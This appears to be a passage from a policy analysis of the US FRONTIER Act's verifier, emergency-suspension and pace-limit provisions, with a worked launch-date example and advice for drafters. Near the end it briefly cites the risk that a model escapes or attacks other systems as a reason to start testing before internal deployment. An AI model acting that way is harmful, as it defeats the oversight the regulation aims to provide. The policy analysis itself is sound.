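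Another clause weakens these defences. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Verifiers would have little reason to be careful other than fear of losing their licence.

Verification requires fees and staff time, and it risks leaking secrets. A shortage of qualified verifiers may be a bigger problem, as it is for OpenAI's blueprint. The FRONTIER Act therefore postpones the verification duty until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never take effect.

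The government office might not be ready either. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's post, even though this official would have to write most of the rules. The June draft gave the work to CAISI, which now receives $15 million a year, and authorised $100 million a year for it. The July bill authorises no budget for the new office beyond fees to cover its register of developers.

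### Power to block a release

A developer has little reason to rush out an unsafe model if it expects officials to block it. The power to block a release can therefore deter developers even when the reward for releasing is too large for any realistic fine to do so. In June, Amodei proposed letting a government agency block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

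The FRONTIER Act would create a narrower power, allowing the Commerce Secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully could lead to up to ten years in prison.

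An inspection system like the one for aircraft requires official approval before any model is released, whereas an emergency power lets developers release a model unless officials intervene. The emergency power places almost no burden on the makers of safe models, but it works only if officials learn of the danger in time. A developer could comply with every rule and still leave officials unaware of a dangerous ability by not running the tests that would reveal it, or by running them badly.

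Under the bill, developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary by the same deadline. The bill does not give the government a routine right to test a model before release, which would be the best way to discover an ability that the developer had missed or hidden.

Officials could also misuse the power, as the Cato Institute has warned about strong AI laws in general. The bill requires written reasons, a prompt hearing if the developer asks, and publication of final orders. But before a final order, a court could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds, so the Secretary could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without a judge looking at the evidence.

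The same section would prohibit the president and every federal agency from using any other route to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might have prevented the sudden order against Fable 5 in June. Officials could get around the prohibition by citing a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

### Limits on pace

Outside an emergency, a developer could satisfy all four designs and still build its next model as fast as it liked. This is the main objection to rules about safety effort. In Gan's model, developers that had to do more safety research put the rest of their computing power into capabilities, and much of the danger remained.

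Amodei's wait would reduce what a developer gains from finishing a model early, because the model could not immediately help build its successor. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The developer would lose research time, and the objection about China applies most strongly to this design.

A company could fairly easily comply only on paper. It could label capabilities research as safety research, which is exempt, argue that its new model is not "significantly" more capable than the last one, or use an unfinished version of the model before training officially ends. A regulator would need records of which models worked on which projects, and people who could tell safety research from capabilities research. The fourth principle therefore depends heavily on the third, since an evaluator inside the company could see both the records and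 the research.

If a developer starts selling its new model after two weeks, a rival could use the model for capabilities research while the developer still has to wait to do so. The law would have to apply to users as well, or require the developer to block such use.

Some critics think the whole approach is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams reports. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act is more cautious than Amodei's proposal. According to Lau and colleagues, it would make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI with little human work. Officials would learn more about the process, but these duties would not slow it.

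### A model ready in March and a rival due in April

Suppose a very large developer finishes training a model on 1 March, and a rival plans to release its own on 12 April. With a short set of tests, the developer could launch on 15 March, four weeks before the rival. A thorough set would take eight weeks and move the launch to 26 April, two weeks after the rival. Assume each law is fully in force and covers both companies.

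| Design | What the developer must do | Earliest launch |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Publish a report by launch day | 15 March |
| Own-plan enforcement, vague plan | Run whatever tests it considers appropriate | 15 March |
| Own-plan enforcement, plan that promises the thorough tests | Finish them, or change the plan | 26 April, or 15 March with a new plan |
| Six-monthly assessment | Cooperate with the verifier | 15 March |
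| Minimum of 20 business days of outside testing | Give testers access from 1 March | 29 March |
| Emergency order on 10 March | Keep the model off the market | About 24 April, or later if a final order follows |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Keep the model out of capabilities research until 30 April or 30 May | 15 March |

If the plan promised the thorough tests and the developer launched on 15 March anyway, the daily fine might run for 42 days, until the tests ended on 26 April, and total $42 million for one violation. In the earlier example with two developers, a fine that was certain had to exceed 16.5% of the prize to make care the better choice, so $42 million would be enough only if the prize were below about $255 million. The developer could avoid even this fine by publishing a weaker plan on 12 March, launching three days later and giving its reasons by 11 April.

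The assessment is due every six months regardless of when a model launches, so it may come months before or after the launch. If the verifier last reported in January, its next report is due in July. The bill also requires an extra report when a new model undermines an earlier finding. Suppose the verifier reached that conclusion on 8 March and reported on 15 March. The developer would have until 22 March to respond, and until 5 April to send the government its response and the verifier's opinion of that response. By then customers would have been using the model for three weeks.

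A minimum testing time is the only one of these rules that reliably moves the date of an ordinary launch. It would also bind the rival, which would have to give testers its model by 15 March to keep its planned launch date. If the minimum were 40 business days, the developer could not launch before 26 April, and the rival could launch on 12 April only if it had given testers its model by 15 February. Whichever company started outside testing first could launch first. Companies could therefore no longer gain a lead by cutting tests short, though they could still gain one by finishing training early.

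The emergency order would change the launch date the most, but only if officials find an imminent catastrophic risk. Without that finding, the launch goes ahead on 15 March. Amodei's wait would not affect this launch, but it would slow the next model. His fifth principle could also delay this launch if the model had passed a set limit without safeguards to match.

### What a drafter has to settle

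The trigger determines which models the law covers. A compute threshold is easy to apply before training starts, but it misses strong models trained with less compute. A drafter could keep the threshold as the default and let an agency add models below it based on test results, as the EU's AI Office can. The agency would also need the power to lower the threshold, a power the FRONTIER Act withholds.

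When required testing should begin depends on where the danger arises. If the main worry is misuse by customers, the law should require a minimum number of days of testing before release. If the worry is that a model will escape or attack other systems, testing has to begin before the developer runs the model internally with tools and network access. In both cases, a minimum testing period is safer than a deadline for the reviewer, because the FDA's experience suggests that deadlines can make reviews worse.

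The drafter has to decide who chooses the auditor, who pays and what happens when there are too few auditors. An agency could assign auditors and bill the developers, which would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. During a shortage, the law could delay the audit requirement, as in the FRONTIER Act, or a government office such as CAISI could do the tests temporarily. Delaying is cheaper, but it gives developers a reason not to help new auditors get started.

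A sanction has to be large compared with the gain from hurrying. A daily fine grows slowly, while much of the benefit of an early launch may come in the first few weeks. Fines based on a share of revenue, as in the EU, suit large companies better. The most direct sanction is an order to hold back the model until the developer completes the missing step. This removes the head start, so nobody has to estimate its value.

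The hardest choice is how to revise the minimum, because tests become outdated quickly and Congress acts slowly. Trahan's office defends the three-year limit on preemption in the June draft as a way to keep Congress engaged. But the draft's transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress could not agree on a replacement, there would be no federal duty to have a plan. A drafter could avoid this by letting only the preemption expire. The federal minimum would then stay in force, an agency could update the tests, and the states would regain the power to add to them.
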